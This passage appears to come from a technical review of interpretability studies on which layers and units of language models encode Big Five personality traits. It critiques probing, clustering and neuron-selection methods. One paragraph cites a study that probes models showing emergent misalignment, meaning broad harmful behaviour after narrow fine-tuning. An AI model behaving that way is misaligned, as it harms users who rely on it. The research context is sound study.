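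For each end of a scale, they generated up to 150 answers and discarded those that another model judged to show too little of the trait. They averaged the activations over the words of each remaining answer, then subtracted the average for one end from the average for the other. The difference is the trait's direction.

Geng and colleagues compared the resulting map of traits with one based on 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters. Traits that people see as going together tended to have similar directions in the model, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets of trait relationships. On the 220 traits that allowed the comparison, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when the instructions gave the trait but no character's name.

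A copied trait word could explain part of this result. Words like "brave" and "bold" already have similar embeddings, so copies of them would also produce similar directions. Averaging over the answer doesn't remove the problem, because attention can still carry information from the instruction to every token of the answer.

Geng and colleagues' last experiment is harder to explain away. They took Wikiquote dialogue by 256 characters, none of whom they had used to find the trait directions, and projected the model's activations onto those directions. The resulting personality profiles agreed with the volunteers' ratings, even though the text was dialogue and not an instruction to behave in a certain way. When a line is famous, the activations may sometimes reflect the speaker's reputation rather than the line itself. Testing dialogue by unknown characters would rule this out.

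The directions come from layer 20 of 28, a relative depth of 0.74. This is good evidence that the layer contains information about personality beyond a copied instruction, but it doesn't establish that layer 20 contains more of it than layer 10.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, suggest another way to separate an instruction from its effect. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, and a judge sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. They calculated separate averages for full and partial role-play, and repeated the procedure with 240 traits. Answers to the same instruction can therefore differ in how fully the model followed it. If a probe's score rose with the judge's rating while the instruction stayed the same, a copy of the instruction could not explain the increase.

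### Layers that other studies chose

Many studies of trait directions choose one layer without comparing it with the others. Lu and colleagues mostly use the middle layer of each model. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) compare tokens rather than layers, and report that averages over the answer give a stronger personality signal than tokens from the prompt. This is a reason to be careful with Ju and colleagues' curves, which very probably describe only the last token of the prompt.

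When researchers did compare layers, they were often looking for the best one to steer. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked better at layer 20 than at layers 5, 10, 15 or 25. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) chose a layer separately for each trait, based on how strongly a small change to the activations affected the next word. Neither result shows which layer a trait is easiest to read from.

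In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined where all five traits can be read from a model's activations. For each trait, they collected the activations of MLP units at the last token for 1,000 pairs of high-pole and low-pole samples. They plotted each layer's activations using principal component analysis, which shows the data along the directions in which they vary most. The two poles formed clearly separate clusters from layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (relative depth 0.39) and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.52), and moved further apart in deeper layers.

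Clusters can overlap on a plot like this even when a linear probe can separate them, as they do on Harada and Hamada's maps, so the plot does not establish that the difference starts in the middle of the network. Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest that it begins before layer 12. By that layer, between 21% of the units (for Agreeableness) and 40% (for Openness) already differed between the poles by more than 0.8 standard deviations. With thousands of units differing that much, a probe could probably have told the poles apart several layers earlier.

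## Why do some studies find personality early and others only in the last third?

By the middle of the network, linear probes can identify which trait a statement describes and which personality a prompt calls for. Yet *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. Harada and Hamada attribute such disagreements between studies mainly to the task, suggesting that models recognise traits early and express them late. That explanation doesn't fit this study, because its models only read statements. A more likely cause is the measure. Cintas and colleagues relied largely on the distance between groups of vectors, which grows when the vectors get longer, even if the groups become no easier to tell apart.

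### Statements that fit a persona and statements that don't

Cintas and colleagues used statements that a language model had written and labelled for 14 personas: five that are each high in one Big Five trait, five that each hold an ethical theory and four that each hold a political view. Each persona has 300 statements that such a person would agree with and 300 that don't fit. For agreeableness, one matching statement is "Everyone should be treated with kindness, dignity and respect", and one that doesn't fit is "I rudely insist on having things done my own way".

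Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Granite and Mistral, with seven or eight billion parameters and 32 layers each, read the statements one at a time. The researchers stored the last token's vector at every layer and reduced it with principal component analysis. They then measured the separation between 100 matching and 100 non-matching statements in several ways, including the distance between the centres of the two groups and the silhouette score. These are the results for Llama 3:

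| Trait | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 27.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 27.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Extraversion | 0.38 | 27.5 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Agreeableness | 0.40 | 27.6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Neuroticism | 0.38 | 27.2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The distances grow 67- to 74-fold. In all three models they are largest in layers 20 to 31, which begin at a relative depth of about 0.65.

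The paper gives exact figures only for layers 1 and 31, though it plots the layers in between. Layer 1 is at a relative depth of 0.03, where little information from the rest of the statement can have reached the last token. A large improvement from there to the last layer could follow almost any path, including a steep rise by layer 6.

### Seventy times the distance, twice the separation

The silhouette score depends only on the ratio between distances. If a statement is on average 2 units from its own group and 8 from the other, its score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If every distance becomes 70 times larger, the two averages are 140 and 560, and the score is still 0.75.

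In Llama 3, the average score for the five traits rises from 0.58 to 0.80. A statement that scores 0.58 is 42% as far from its own group as from the other group, and one that scores 0.80 is 20% as far. By this measure the groups become about twice as distinct, while the distance between them grows about seventyfold.

In Mistral, the distances grow 48- to 67-fold between layers 1 and 31, but the silhouette score falls for all five traits. It drops from 0.46 to 0.33 for extraversion and from 0.39 to 0.20 for neuroticism, though for conscientiousness the fall is smaller than the variation between runs. From the same vectors, a researcher who used distance would conclude that Mistral separates the poles much better at layer 31 than at layer 1, while one who used silhouette scores would conclude that it separates them less well.

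There are also reasons to doubt that the published scores describe the labelled groups at all. A silhouette score of 0.5 to 0.64 indicates fairly distinct groups, but Cintas and colleagues describe the groups in the initial layer as overlapping considerably. They also tried k-means, a method that divides points into clusters without using the labels, on Llama 3's last layer. If the two neuroticism groups had a silhouette score of 0.80, k-means should have found them easily, but only 63% of the statements it identified as neurotic were in fact neurotic. The paper also says that each of five runs used a fresh random sample, yet most of the scores are identical to several decimal places.

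All this would make sense if the researchers had calculated the scores for clusters found by an algorithm instead of for matching and non-matching statements, but the paper doesn't say that they did. The distances at layer 31 are also nearly the same for all 14 personas, from agreeableness to moral nihilism, ranging from 26.8 to 28.2. This may be because the collections have something in common, such as how the statements end.

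Other results in the paper do depend on the labels. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, k-means has an average precision of about 0.83 in the last layer, with a standard deviation of 0.37. We would expect these values if k-means separated the groups almost perfectly in five runs out of six and swapped the names of the two clusters in the sixth. So the last layer does separate the poles of at least these three traits, but we don't know how much earlier a similar separation exists.

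### Dimensions that belong to one trait or to all five

Cintas and colleagues searched only Llama 3's last layer for dimensions specific to each persona, because the separation seemed strongest there. A dimension here is one of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, not a unit of an MLP block. Their search method, Deep Scan, looks for the combination of statements and dimensions whose values deviate most from those of the non-matching statements.

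Of the 4,096 dimensions, 312 (7.6%) are in the sets for all five traits. Each trait also has between 62 and 209 dimensions (1.5% to 5.1%) that are only in its own set. Cintas and colleagues take this as a sign that traits have fairly distinct activation patterns.

However, the sets are large, with 1,721 to 2,692 dimensions each in the paper's comparison with other methods. Five random sets of those sizes would share about 185 dimensions, and each would have between 53 and 141 unique ones. The sharing is therefore clearly above chance, but the numbers of unique dimensions are not far from it. Elsewhere the paper lists sets of only about 1,200 dimensions for three of the traits. Random sets that small would have around 300 unique dimensions each, more than the researchers found.

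Deep Scan also compares depths without relying on distance. For three traits, Cintas and colleagues report how well the selected dimensions pick out matching statements. In layer 1, precision is 0.39 to 0.60 and recall is below 0.25, which is no better than guessing. In layer 31, both are above 0.95. These results are better evidence than the distances of a real improvement with depth, but they again cover only the two ends of the network.

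### Vectors get longer with depth

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so we would expect the stream's vectors to get longer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that they grow rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B. The extra length has little effect on what the next layer computes, because each attention and MLP block first rescales its input to a standard size. It does affect distances that researchers measure in the unscaled stream.

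Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, measured the length of the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the Llama model that Cintas and colleagues used. The length was below 1.11 at the embedding, had a median of 28.1 at layer 24, and reached about 74 at layer 32. It therefore grew at least 67-fold, similar to the growth in the distances between the groups. The match may be partly luck, since the prompts differ and Shin started from the embedding, not from layer 1. But the growth from layer 24 to layer 32 alone would make the distances 2.6 times larger even if the angles between vectors stayed the same.

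Treating this growth as a single factor for all vectors in a layer is a reasonable simplification. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that, in seven models, vectors in the same layer have nearly the same length and differ mostly in direction.

Suppose an early layer contains eight statements, and we look at one direction of the residual stream. The four agreeable statements have the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, with an average of 0.2. The four disagreeable ones have −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and 0.2, with an average of −0.2. A probe that calls everything above zero agreeable is right for six of the eight. Now suppose that by the last layer every vector is 70 times longer and nothing else has changed:

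| | Early layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of agreeable statements | 0.2 | 14 |
| Average of disagreeable statements | −0.2 | −14 |
| Distance between the averages | 0.4 | 28 |
| Silhouette score | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Probe accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The distances are close to those for Llama 3, but the last layer is no better than the early one for telling the groups apart. This holds for any linear probe, because dividing its weights by 70 exactly cancels the longer vectors. (In practice, a probe whose training penalises large weights can do slightly better on longer vectors, unless the researchers standardise them first.)

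Growth at a constant percentage rate can also look like a late jump. If the distance in Llama 3 grew by 15% at every layer, it would rise from 0.4 at layer 1 to about 27 at layer 31. It would be only a fifth of its final value at layer 20 and would not reach half until layer 26. On a plot with a linear scale, most of the growth would appear to happen in the last third.

How much vectors lengthen depends on the model. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found 8.8-fold growth in a Llama model and 3.1-fold growth in GPT-J over the five layers it sampled. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports 1.5-fold growth in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base. This makes raw distances hard to compare across models. Cintas and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 separates personas better than Mistral does, partly because its distances are several times larger. The silhouette scores give the same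 ranking, so the conclusion may still be right.

A few unusual tokens can distort the distances further. In Granite's last layer, the distance is between 17 and 19 for four traits, but 2,074 for openness. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examines "massive activations", in which particular tokens have vectors far longer than the rest. The outlier could occur because some of the openness statements end in such a token, but nobody seems to have checked.

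Longer vectors can't explain every late result. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares the activations of a base model and a model fine-tuned for a trait at each layer. It uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between vectors, and concludes that deeper layers hold increasingly trait-specific features. The differences seem to depend on the text having something to do with personality, because the two models showed no significant difference on maths problems. When the text is related to personality, small differences could still add up on the way to the output, since fine-tuning changes many layers.

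### Does recognition come early and expression late?

Harada and Hamada apply the distinction between recognition and expression to the studies by Cintas et al. and Ju et al., but only Ju et al. told their models which personality to adopt.

Their explanation could still be partly right, because many of the persona statements are in the first person. After "I am quiet, reserved, and seek out alone time", a language model has to predict how the same speaker would continue, which is a little like answering in character. This would matter most in the last layers. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* leaves those layers out of its analysis because the last token's vector there should mostly reflect the token the model is about to produce. Rewriting the statements in the third person would show how much the late separation depends on the first-person wording.

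The distinction between recognition and expression fits studies in which models do take on a persona. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) had eight models adopt liberal or conservative viewpoints, then used probes to read how true or moral the models represented various statements to be. The viewpoint made almost no difference to the probes' results in early layers, but it did by a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, probes could identify the personality named in the prompt well before that depth. An instruction may therefore be detectable in early layers but not affect how the model represents other things until near the middle of the network.

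*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it probes for two different labels in the same models, which misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The probes' scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. For labels based on the models' assessments of themselves, the score was above 0.9 from layer 8 onward. For harmful behaviour, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 and was highest around layers 32 to 48. The kind of probe was the same, so the difference must come from the labels or the text behind them. However, misbehaviour isn't a Big Five trait, and self-assessment questions may contain more obvious cues than harmful answers do.

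### Two poles or five traits

Cintas and colleagues separated agreeable statements from disagreeable ones, while Harada and Hamada sorted statements by trait, regardless of whether they described its high or low pole. A model can recognise that "Feels little sympathy for others" is about Agreeableness from the words "sympathy" and "others", but it must also take account of "little" to place the statement at the low pole. Combining words this way requires attention between tokens, so the pole could become readable in later layers than the trait.

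If so, the delay need not extend to the last third. Zheng and colleagues also compared poles, and their clusters were already distinct at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a relative depth of 0.39. Each BFI-2 item has both a trait and a pole, so researchers could train a trait probe and a pole probe on the vectors that Harada and Hamada used. The model, prompt and statements would be the same, so any remaining difference in depth would be due to the label.

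### A difference can be readable before it is large

As on Harada and Hamada's maps, groups can overlap on the main principal components even when a linear probe can separate them. If statement length or topic causes more variation than the trait does, the groups separate on those components only once the trait becomes one of the largest differences between the statements.

In layer 18 of Llama 3.3 70B, Frising and Balcells found that the direction in which activations varied most was almost perpendicular to the directions that predicted trait scores, so anyone who looked only along it would have missed most of what the regression found. The principal components that Cintas and colleagues kept cover 66% to 90% of the variation, and a small difference between a trait's poles in the early layers could easily be in the rest.

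### Where a curve starts and where it peaks

Even when researchers use the same measure, they can summarise the same curve in different ways. In Llama-3-8B, Harada and Hamada's probes reach high accuracy by about layer 6 and do best at layer 16, and one could report either layer as the place where the model represents traits. Geng and colleagues compared the relationships between traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with those in human ratings. The match was strongest at layer 20 of 28, and longer vectors don't explain this peak because correlation is unaffected by vector length. But the match was statistically significant in every layer they evaluated, so the peak doesn't mean that the structure is missing earlier.

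An early start isn't always meaningful either. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of emotions, some probes did well in very early layers but poorly when applied to later ones. The paper suggests that these probes relied on superficial features such as sentence length. That is plausible, but the probes could also have failed because the model represented the same meaning in a different direction in later layers. Papers would be much easier to compare if they reported the first layer to reach, say, 90% of the maximum, along with the peak and a baseline from the words alone.

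The table lists the main results with their tasks and measures. The relative depths are only roughly comparable, because some describe where a signal begins and others where it is strongest.

| Study | What the model does | Measure | Depth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Hamada | Names the trait a statement describes | Accuracy of a five-way linear probe | High by 0.2, then flat |
| Ju and colleagues | Receives an instruction to adopt one of three personalities | V-information of a linear probe | 80% of maximum at 0.13–0.23 in Llama 3.1 8B; full from 0.39 |
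| Zheng and colleagues | Processes high-pole and low-pole samples | Clusters of MLP activations on principal components | From 0.39 in Llama 3, 0.52 in Qwen2.5 |
| *Persona Perspectives* | Adopts a political viewpoint | Effect of the viewpoint on truth and morality probes | Emerges by 0.4–0.5 |
| Frising and Balcells | Receives an instruction to answer in keeping with an adjective | Separation of high-pole and low-pole adjectives | Best in middle to late layers |
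| Geng and colleagues | Answers in character | Match with human ratings of how traits relate | Peak at 0.74, significant in all layers evaluated |
| *Personality Vector* | Processes text, with and without fine-tuning for a trait | Cosine similarity between two models | More trait-specific in deeper layers |
| Cintas and colleagues | Reads a statement, with no further task | Distance between matching and non-matching statements | Largest from 0.65 to 1.0 |

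## Which units respond to each trait, and in which layers do they lie?

A linear probe adds up thousands of numbers, so it can detect a trait in a layer where no single unit responds to that trait. Several teams have therefore searched for individual units that respond to a trait, most of them in the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Harada and Hamada found that units selective for a trait cluster in two bands, one starting a fifth of the way through the network and the other near the middle. Deng and colleagues, who compared answers given in character, found most of their units in the deeper layers. For Agreeableness, the teams' lists range from 1,000 units to about 42,000.

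### Scoring a unit by how it ranks the statements

To score a unit for Agreeableness, Harada and Hamada rank the 60 BFI-2 items by the unit's activation, highest first, and check how close to the top the 12 Agreeableness items come. Their measure is Average Precision. Going down the ranking, you stop at each Agreeableness item and work out what share of the items so far are about Agreeableness. The score is the average of these shares:

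AP = (1/P) × Σ (k / rₖ)

P is the number of items about the trait, and rₖ is the rank of the k-th one. Here is an example with six items and invented activations:

| Rank | Statement | Trait | Activation | Share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is compassionate, has a soft heart | Agreeableness | 2.1 | 1/1 |
| 2 | Prefers to have others take charge | Extraversion | 1.4 | |
| 3 | Feels little sympathy for others | Agreeableness | 0.9 | 2/3 |
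| 4 | Is talkative | Extraversion | 0.2 | |
| 5 | Is full of energy | Extraversion | −0.3 | |
| 6 | Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up | Conscientiousness | −0.8 | |

The unit's score for Agreeableness is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. It would be 1 if the two Agreeableness items came first and 0.27 if they came last. For the full questionnaire, with 12 relevant items among 60, a random ranking scores 0.25 on average.

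The score depends only on the order of the items, so longer vectors in later layers can't inflate it as they can inflate distances. But a unit whose activation varies by a thousandth between statements can still get a perfect score, even if that difference doesn't affect anything the model does next.

The measure also gives higher scores to units that respond to the topic than to units that respond to one pole. A unit that responded equally to kind and unkind statements, and to nothing else, would score 1. A unit that responded most strongly to the six kind items and most weakly to the six unkind ones would score only 0.58, even though it would track kindness perfectly.

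### Two bands of layers

For each trait, Harada and Hamada keep the 1,000 units with the highest scores, or 0.22% of the 458,752 units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These units concentrate in layers 6–11 and 16–19, at relative depths of 0.19–0.35 and 0.52–0.61. An even spread would put about 31 in each layer. In their abstract, they write that selective units are most common in the "mid layers", which fits the second range better than the first.

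The bands begin at layers 6 and 16, roughly where probe accuracy levels off and peaks, respectively. Harada and Hamada suggest that an earlier stage organises the cues in a statement into selective units and a later stage reuses this information for something else.

The later stage may simply be the choice of an answer. The model has to name a trait, so some units in layers 16–19 may respond to the label it is about to give rather than to the statement. Having the model answer with an arbitrary letter for each trait, and changing the letters between runs, would help to separate the two, because only the units that respond to the label would change their responses with the letters.

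Agreeableness units are already plentiful in the earliest layers, while units for Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness are scarce there and become more common in the middle and late layers. Harada and Hamada note that the early Agreeableness units are consistent with instruction tuning, which rewards cooperative answers.

Some units may be responding to wording rather than to a trait. Most Agreeableness items contain the word "others", which is very rare in the rest of the questionnaire. A unit that only detected this word would score about 0.7 for Agreeableness, and detecting a word takes very little processing.

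Keeping 1,000 units for every trait could also distort the comparison. If only 400 units respond to a trait, the other 600 on its list will be units that ranked its items highly by chance, which can lie in any layer, including the first few. A trait with thousands of responsive units in the middle layers would fill its list from there and would seem to be missing from the early layers. The score of the thousandth unit for each trait would show whether this is a problem.

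### What shuffled labels would yield

With 458,752 candidates and only 60 statements, some units will look selective by chance. If a unit ranked the statements at random, the probability that its top four were all about Agreeableness would be

12/60 × 11/59 × 10/58 × 9/57 ≈ 0.001

That is about one unit in 985, so we would expect around 470 such units in the whole model, and 67 whose top five were all about Agreeableness. We can also measure how often a unit ranks an Agreeableness item above an item about another trait. An average unit would do so half the time, but the thousandth best of 458,752 random rankings would do so about 76% of the time.

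The obvious control is to shuffle the trait labels among the 60 items and rescore every unit, many times over. Harada and Hamada report no such control. Without it, we can't tell how many of the 1,000 units selected for each trait really respond to it, because picking the top 1,000 would give 1,000 units even if none did.

The bands are harder to explain by chance than the number of units. Averaged over many shuffles of the labels, each layer would supply about 31 of the top 1,000 units. A layer's count would typically vary by only five or six if the units were independent, but they aren't, because all the units in a layer take the same vector as input. When one unit happens to fit the shuffled labels, many others in its layer may fit them too, so a band could appear by chance. Repeating the shuffle would show how often this happens.

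A stricter control would test whether the units respond to whole traits or only to single facets. A unit that responded only to the four items about tidiness, one facet of Conscientiousness, would score at least 0.43 for that trait, well above chance. Researchers could keep each facet's four items together but combine the 15 facets at random into five invented traits, which can be done in about 1.4 million ways. If the Big Five grouping gave no higher scores than most of the random groupings, the units would be better described as facet units.

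### Little overlap between traits

To find out whether different traits share units, Harada and Hamada use a much looser cut-off, the top 10% for each trait, or about 45,900 units. They measure overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Two random sets of this size would share about 4,600 units and have a coefficient of 0.053. They divide the observed coefficient by this value, so a result of 1 means the same overlap as between random sets. The result is far below 1 for every pair of traits.

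They conclude that most selective units belong to a single trait, but point out that their method looks for units that distinguish one trait from all the others. The Agreeableness and Extraversion items can't both fill the top of a unit's ranking, so a high score for one trait makes a high score for another less likely, even with shuffled labels. If the score were the average rank of a trait's items, shuffled labels would give a normalised overlap of about 0.4. Average Precision probably behaves similarly, so 0.4 is a fairer benchmark than the value of 1 expected from random sets.

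The pattern of overlap also differs from how the traits correlate in people. Psychologists often group the Big Five into two broader factors, Stability (Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and low Neuroticism) and Plasticity (Extraversion and Openness). In the model, however, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness share comparatively few units, while Extraversion shares comparatively many with several traits. Harada and Hamada compare the two patterns by eye and don't report a correlation between them.

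There was little reason to expect a match. In people, the correlation means that kind people tend to be tidy. A unit that responds to kind and unkind statements alike can't reflect this, whatever other traits it responds to. Extraversion may have a higher overlap because its items have the least wording in common, as Song and colleagues found for an older questionnaire. If few units respond strongly to Extraversion, many of its top 10% will be there by chance, which would raise its overlap with other traits towards 0.4.

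### Units that fire more often for one pole

Deng and colleagues look for units using text that the model writes itself. Their dataset, PersonalityBench, has about 36,000 questions for each trait, most of them small dilemmas. In one, a friend asks to borrow money that you have saved for a training course. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers the questions twice, once with a prompt describing a personality high in the trait and once with a prompt describing one low in it.

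For each unit, the researchers then compare the firing rate, the share of generated tokens on which it is active, between the two sets of answers:

δ = firing rate in high-pole answers − firing rate in low-pole answers

They keep a unit if δ is above 10 percentage points or below −10. For example, a unit that fires on 46% of tokens in agreeable answers and 31% of tokens in disagreeable ones has a δ of 15 points, so it counts as a unit for high Agreeableness.

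Deng and colleagues put the number of units per trait at around 20,000, but according to Zheng and colleagues' counts, that covers only one pole of a trait. Agreeableness, for example, has 21,008 high-pole units and 21,083 low-pole units. The totals for both poles range from 27,275 for Conscientiousness to 59,983 for Openness, or 6% to 13% of all units in the model.

Agreeable and disagreeable answers differ in many ways besides agreeableness, so a unit could pass the threshold for a trait by responding to something else. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a neurotic answer lists worries that begin with "what if". A unit that fires on question marks could pass the threshold for Neuroticism, although it would fire just as often on the questions in a quiz. Chance is not much of a concern, because the firing rates are averages over a huge number of tokens.

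The method also ignores how strongly a unit is active. If a unit's activation is around 3 in agreeable answers and around 1 in disagreeable ones, it fires on nearly every token in both, so its δ is close to zero and the method excludes it. Harada and Hamada's ranking would detect this difference.

Deng and colleagues describe one unit in detail, the 12,975th in layer 15. Most of its values are above zero when the model is told to be agreeable and below zero when it is told to be disagreeable. The negative values lie close together, as one would expect from an activation function that pushes negative values towards zero. The researchers compare the unit to a well-known "sentiment neuron" in an older language model, whose sign followed the sentiment of a product review.

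### Deeper layers or middle layers?

That unit lies near the middle of the network, but Deng and colleagues report that personality units are mainly in the deeper layers. They suggest this is because more complex knowledge emerges there. Another explanation is that the last layers help pick the next word. The two poles of a trait use different words, so units that promote those words will fire at different rates, and many of those units will be in the last layers.

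In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same method but reach a different conclusion. They use the same questions and threshold of 10 points, and one of their two models is also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But they sort the questions into 30 topics, such as money or travel, and search for units within each topic. In every topic they show, the middle layers contain the most units.

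The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. That result comes from a plot of eight selected layers and eight topics for a single trait, Conscientiousness. In an appendix that covers all layers, Wei and colleagues write that the units are densest in the "middle and final layers". A curve that rises in the middle and again at the end would fit that description, and the second rise would be easy to miss on a plot of only eight layers. "Deeper layers" is also vague, since it could mean the last few layers or the whole second half.

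If a real difference remains, the topics could explain it. A unit might separate careful from careless answers by 15 points in questions about money and not at all in the other 29 topics. It would pass the threshold within that topic, but its average difference over all 30 topics would be half a point, so Deng and colleagues would discard it. If units like this are more common in the middle layers, searching topic by topic would shift the distribution towards the middle. The choice of trait could matter too, because Deng and colleagues' plot covers all five.

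Wei and colleagues argue that topic matters a great deal. They represent each topic by the firing rates of its units and plot the results with principal component analysis. The largest distance between two topics for the same trait is comparable to the distance between different traits. Topics with similar meanings also lie close together, which suggests the variation is not just noise.

However, the way they build these vectors exaggerates the distances. Each entry is the unit's full firing rate if its δ passes the threshold and zero otherwise. A unit that fires on 60% of tokens, with a δ of 10.1 points in one topic and 9.9 in another, behaves almost identically in both, but its entry is 0.6 in one vector and 0 in the other. Using the δ values themselves, without a threshold, would avoid this.

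### How many units count as personality units?

Zheng and colleagues compare the poles before the model has written anything. They use prompts based on PersonalityBench, with one of 80 descriptions for the high or the low pole, and read each unit at the last token of the prompt. To measure how much a single unit differs between the poles, they use Cohen's d:

d = (average for high pole − average for low pole) / standard deviation

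If a unit averages 0.6 for agreeable prompts and 0.2 for disagreeable ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, Cohen's d is 0.8. Psychologists conventionally call this a large effect. But a guess about whether a prompt is agreeable or disagreeable, based on this unit alone, would be right only about 66% of the time, assuming the activations follow a bell curve.

In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the clusters for the two poles become distinct, 21% to 40% of the units pass this cut-off, depending on the trait. In layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share ranges from 34% for Conscientiousness to 50% for Openness. For Openness in Llama, changing the cut-off to 0.5 raises the share from 40% to 60%, and changing it to 1 lowers the share to 30%.

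These shares are too high for the units to be specialists in personality. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of the vector that enters its MLP block. If an instruction shifts this vector in one direction, almost every unit will change to some extent, because hardly any unit's weights are exactly perpendicular to the shift. This alone can make thousands of units differ between the poles. It would be useful to know how many units differ as much between two instructions unrelated to personality, such as answering in British or American spelling.

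Zheng and colleagues therefore add a second condition to the requirement of an absolute d above 0.8. A unit must also be among the 0.5% in its layer with the largest difference in raw activation, which leaves about 72 units per layer. They apply this selection only to layers 12–31 and take roughly the same number of units from each, so the list can't show which layers have the most personality units.

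The table shows how much the number of Agreeableness units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct depends on these choices.

| Study | Comparison | Cut-off | Agreeableness units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Hamada | Agreeableness items and all other items | Top 1,000 by Average Precision | 1,000 |
| Deng and colleagues | Agreeable and disagreeable answers | Firing rates differ by over 10 points | 42,091 |
| Zheng and colleagues, first condition | Agreeable and disagreeable prompts | Cohen's d above 0.8 in size | 3,067 in layer 12 alone |
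| Zheng and colleagues, both conditions | Agreeable and disagreeable prompts | As above, and in the top 0.5% of the layer | 1,407 in layers 12–31 |

A phrase like "the model's agreeableness neurons" therefore means little without the cut-off. All three teams worked with the same model, so it would be easy to check how much their lists overlap. By chance, about 92 of Harada and Hamada's 1,000 Agreeableness units would also be among the 42,091 selected by Deng and colleagues' method. A much higher number would be good evidence that some units are involved in both recognising and expressing a trait.

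### Features found with sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes lists of units hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separately trained network that rewrites a layer's vector as a sum of a few "features" chosen from tens of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders for every layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with the same 32-layer design as Llama-3-8B. For each trait, they had another model write 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair start with the same situation, but one ends with a reaction typical of someone high in the trait and the other with a reaction typical of someone low in it. After a friend's break-up, for example, one speaker offers warm support and the other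 prefers logic to comfort. They kept features that were active in many more sentences of one kind than of the other, then checked whether amplifying a feature changed the model's answers as expected.

They present one feature per trait. The counts below are from reworded versions of the 500 pairs.

| Trait | Layer | Relative depth | Active in high-pole sentences | Active in low-pole sentences | Often most active on |
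|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6 | 0.19 | 208 | 113 | "unconventional", "norms" |
| Conscientiousness | 7 | 0.23 | 349 | 20 | full stops |
| Agreeableness | 9 | 0.29 | 224 | 64 | "gently", "empathy" |
| Neuroticism | 12 | 0.39 | 252 | 101 | "feel", "overwhelmed" |
| Extraversion | 13 | 0.42 | 446 | 148 | "energy", "enthusiasm" |

Four of the five features respond largely to words commonly associated with their traits. The exception is the Conscientiousness feature, for which full stops make up 86% of the tokens on which it is most active. Both high-pole and low-pole sentences end in a full stop, yet the feature is active in 349 high-pole sentences and only 20 low-pole ones. It must therefore respond to information that attention has carried to the full stop from earlier in the sentence.

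Zhang and colleagues take the results on the reworded sentences as evidence that the features capture meaning and not just particular words. The test is weaker than it seems because the reworded sentences can still contain words that strongly activate the features. In the paper's example, "kindness and hope" becomes "compassion and optimism", and "compassion" is one of the words that most activate the Agreeableness feature.

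All five features are in the first half of the network, but this doesn't show that traits are represented there, because Zhang and colleagues chose them as examples from a larger number of candidates, partly for their effect on the model's answers. One candidate for Conscientiousness in layer 23 was active in 88% of high-pole sentences and 10% of low-pole ones, but amplifying it hardly changed what the model wrote. For the same reason, the order of the traits in the table isn't evidence against Agreeableness being represented from an early layer.

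Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, found trait features in the same model at layer 19 (relative depth 0.61), the only layer they examined. They used an existing autoencoder for that layer, and argued from work on other models that features are easiest to interpret at 60–70% of a network's depth.

Courtis and Hu's results are more informative about how many features a trait involves. For each trait, they searched for the combination of features that best brought out the trait without making the model worse at a general knowledge test. The best combination for Extraversion had 13 features, nine to strengthen and four to suppress, while the best for Conscientiousness had 39. For Openness, the search selected 25 features to strengthen. Courtis and Hu infer that the model represents Extraversion more compactly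 than Openness. That may be true, but their initial search allowed at most 25 features of each kind, so the figure for Openness could partly reflect that limit.

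## Does changing those layers and units change what the model says?

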